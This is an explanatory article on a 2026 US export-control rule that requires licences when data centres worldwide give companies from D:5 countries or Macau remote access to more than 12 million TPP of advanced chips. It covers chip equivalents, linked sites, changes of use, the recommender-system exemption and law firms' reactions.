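Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could legally rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud.

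The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will give companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, BIS (2026) wrote that it aimed to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI", following an executive order.

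The customers must be from arms-embargoed countries, but the data centre can be anywhere in the world, such as Malaysia, Japan or Germany. The summary in CyberScoop's news report *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly places the data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, 573 MI325Xs or exactly 200 B300s. Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so two racks are below the limit and three are above it. The limit also equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 cutoff, so it is unclear which chip, if any, BIS had in mind.

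A company with access to 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. But it could match the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. The limit rules out training on the scale of today's leading models but allows a company to train a model like the best of late 2024.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for partner countries, a buyer had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside those countries for training models with 10²⁶ operations or more. To keep that promise, an operator would have to know what its customers were doing with the chips. The TPP limit instead requires an operator to know who its customers are and how many chips they can use, which is easier to check from contracts and billing records. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, chip factories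 and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries.

### What counts as access

TPP measures speed, not the amount of computing done. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year is below the limit, while one that rents 1,000 for a month is above it, despite getting less than an eighth as many chip-hours. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so an operator has to convert its records into the number of chips a customer could use at once. The safest figure is the highest number available to the customer at any one time.

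An operator may also have several Chinese customers, each with access to less than 12 million TPP. It is unclear whether BIS would count them separately or together, because its summary refers to supplying "companies", while its explanation of the new section refers to access for "an entity". Until BIS clarifies this, an operator would be wise to add up the TPP that all of them can access.

The control covers both tiers of 3A090, so lower-tier chips such as the A30 also count. The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas, by contrast, counted only upper-tier chips. Nvidia's H20 is outside both tiers, so it probably doesn't count towards the limit.

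### Linked data centres

The 12 million limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count as linked if their network, which can be digital, lets them pool resources, share work and keep copies of each other's data "as a unified whole".

Suppose an operator gives a Chinese company access to 500 H100s in Japan and 500 in Germany. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, so neither exceeds the limit if they run independently. If they are linked, their total of about 15.8 million exceeds it, and the operator's suppliers need a licence.

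Without this provision, an operator could stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. But cloud companies commonly connect their data centres so that one can take over if another fails, and it is unclear how much of this networking makes them a "unified whole". Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau from the rest.

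A customer can also split its rentals among operators. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, it would have 7,000 in total, but each operator would provide only about 11.1 million TPP. The linking provision does not seem to cover this unless the operators connect their sites. The company would have trouble training a single large model across ten separate networks, but it could easily use them to run copies of a finished model or many small experiments.

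### Existing customers and changes of use

The control also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the limit, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence, even if they had no role in the original sale. Putting the chips into foreign-made equipment does not remove this requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

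Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 (until 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

### The exception for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These programs choose which products, videos or posts to show each user, usually by predicting what the person will click on or watch. BIS wrote that the systems used by online shops and social media companies do not pose the same national security threat as other uses. A Chinese shopping company could therefore use 5,000 H100s in another operator's Brazilian data centre to recommend products without triggering this control.

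These systems can't be identified by their TPP, because the same GPUs can recommend products during the day and train a language model at night. The operator would have to know what its customer was running, which a limit on TPP otherwise makes largely unnecessary. If the customer switched the chips to a non-exempt use, the provision on changes of use should apply.

The exception also leaves the other licence requirements in place, including the one for shipments to Brazil.

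### First reactions

Law firms advising the affected companies gave the first detailed responses. Wiley Rein thinks the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not completely overturn it. Below the limit, a data centre can still rent chips to a Chinese company.

Morrison Foerster say industry had expected only some of the changes. They identify the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. They also dispute part of BIS's account of the law before November, calling its claims about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely "significant but contestable". If BIS tried to penalise operators for those arrangements, those that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would be most exposed.
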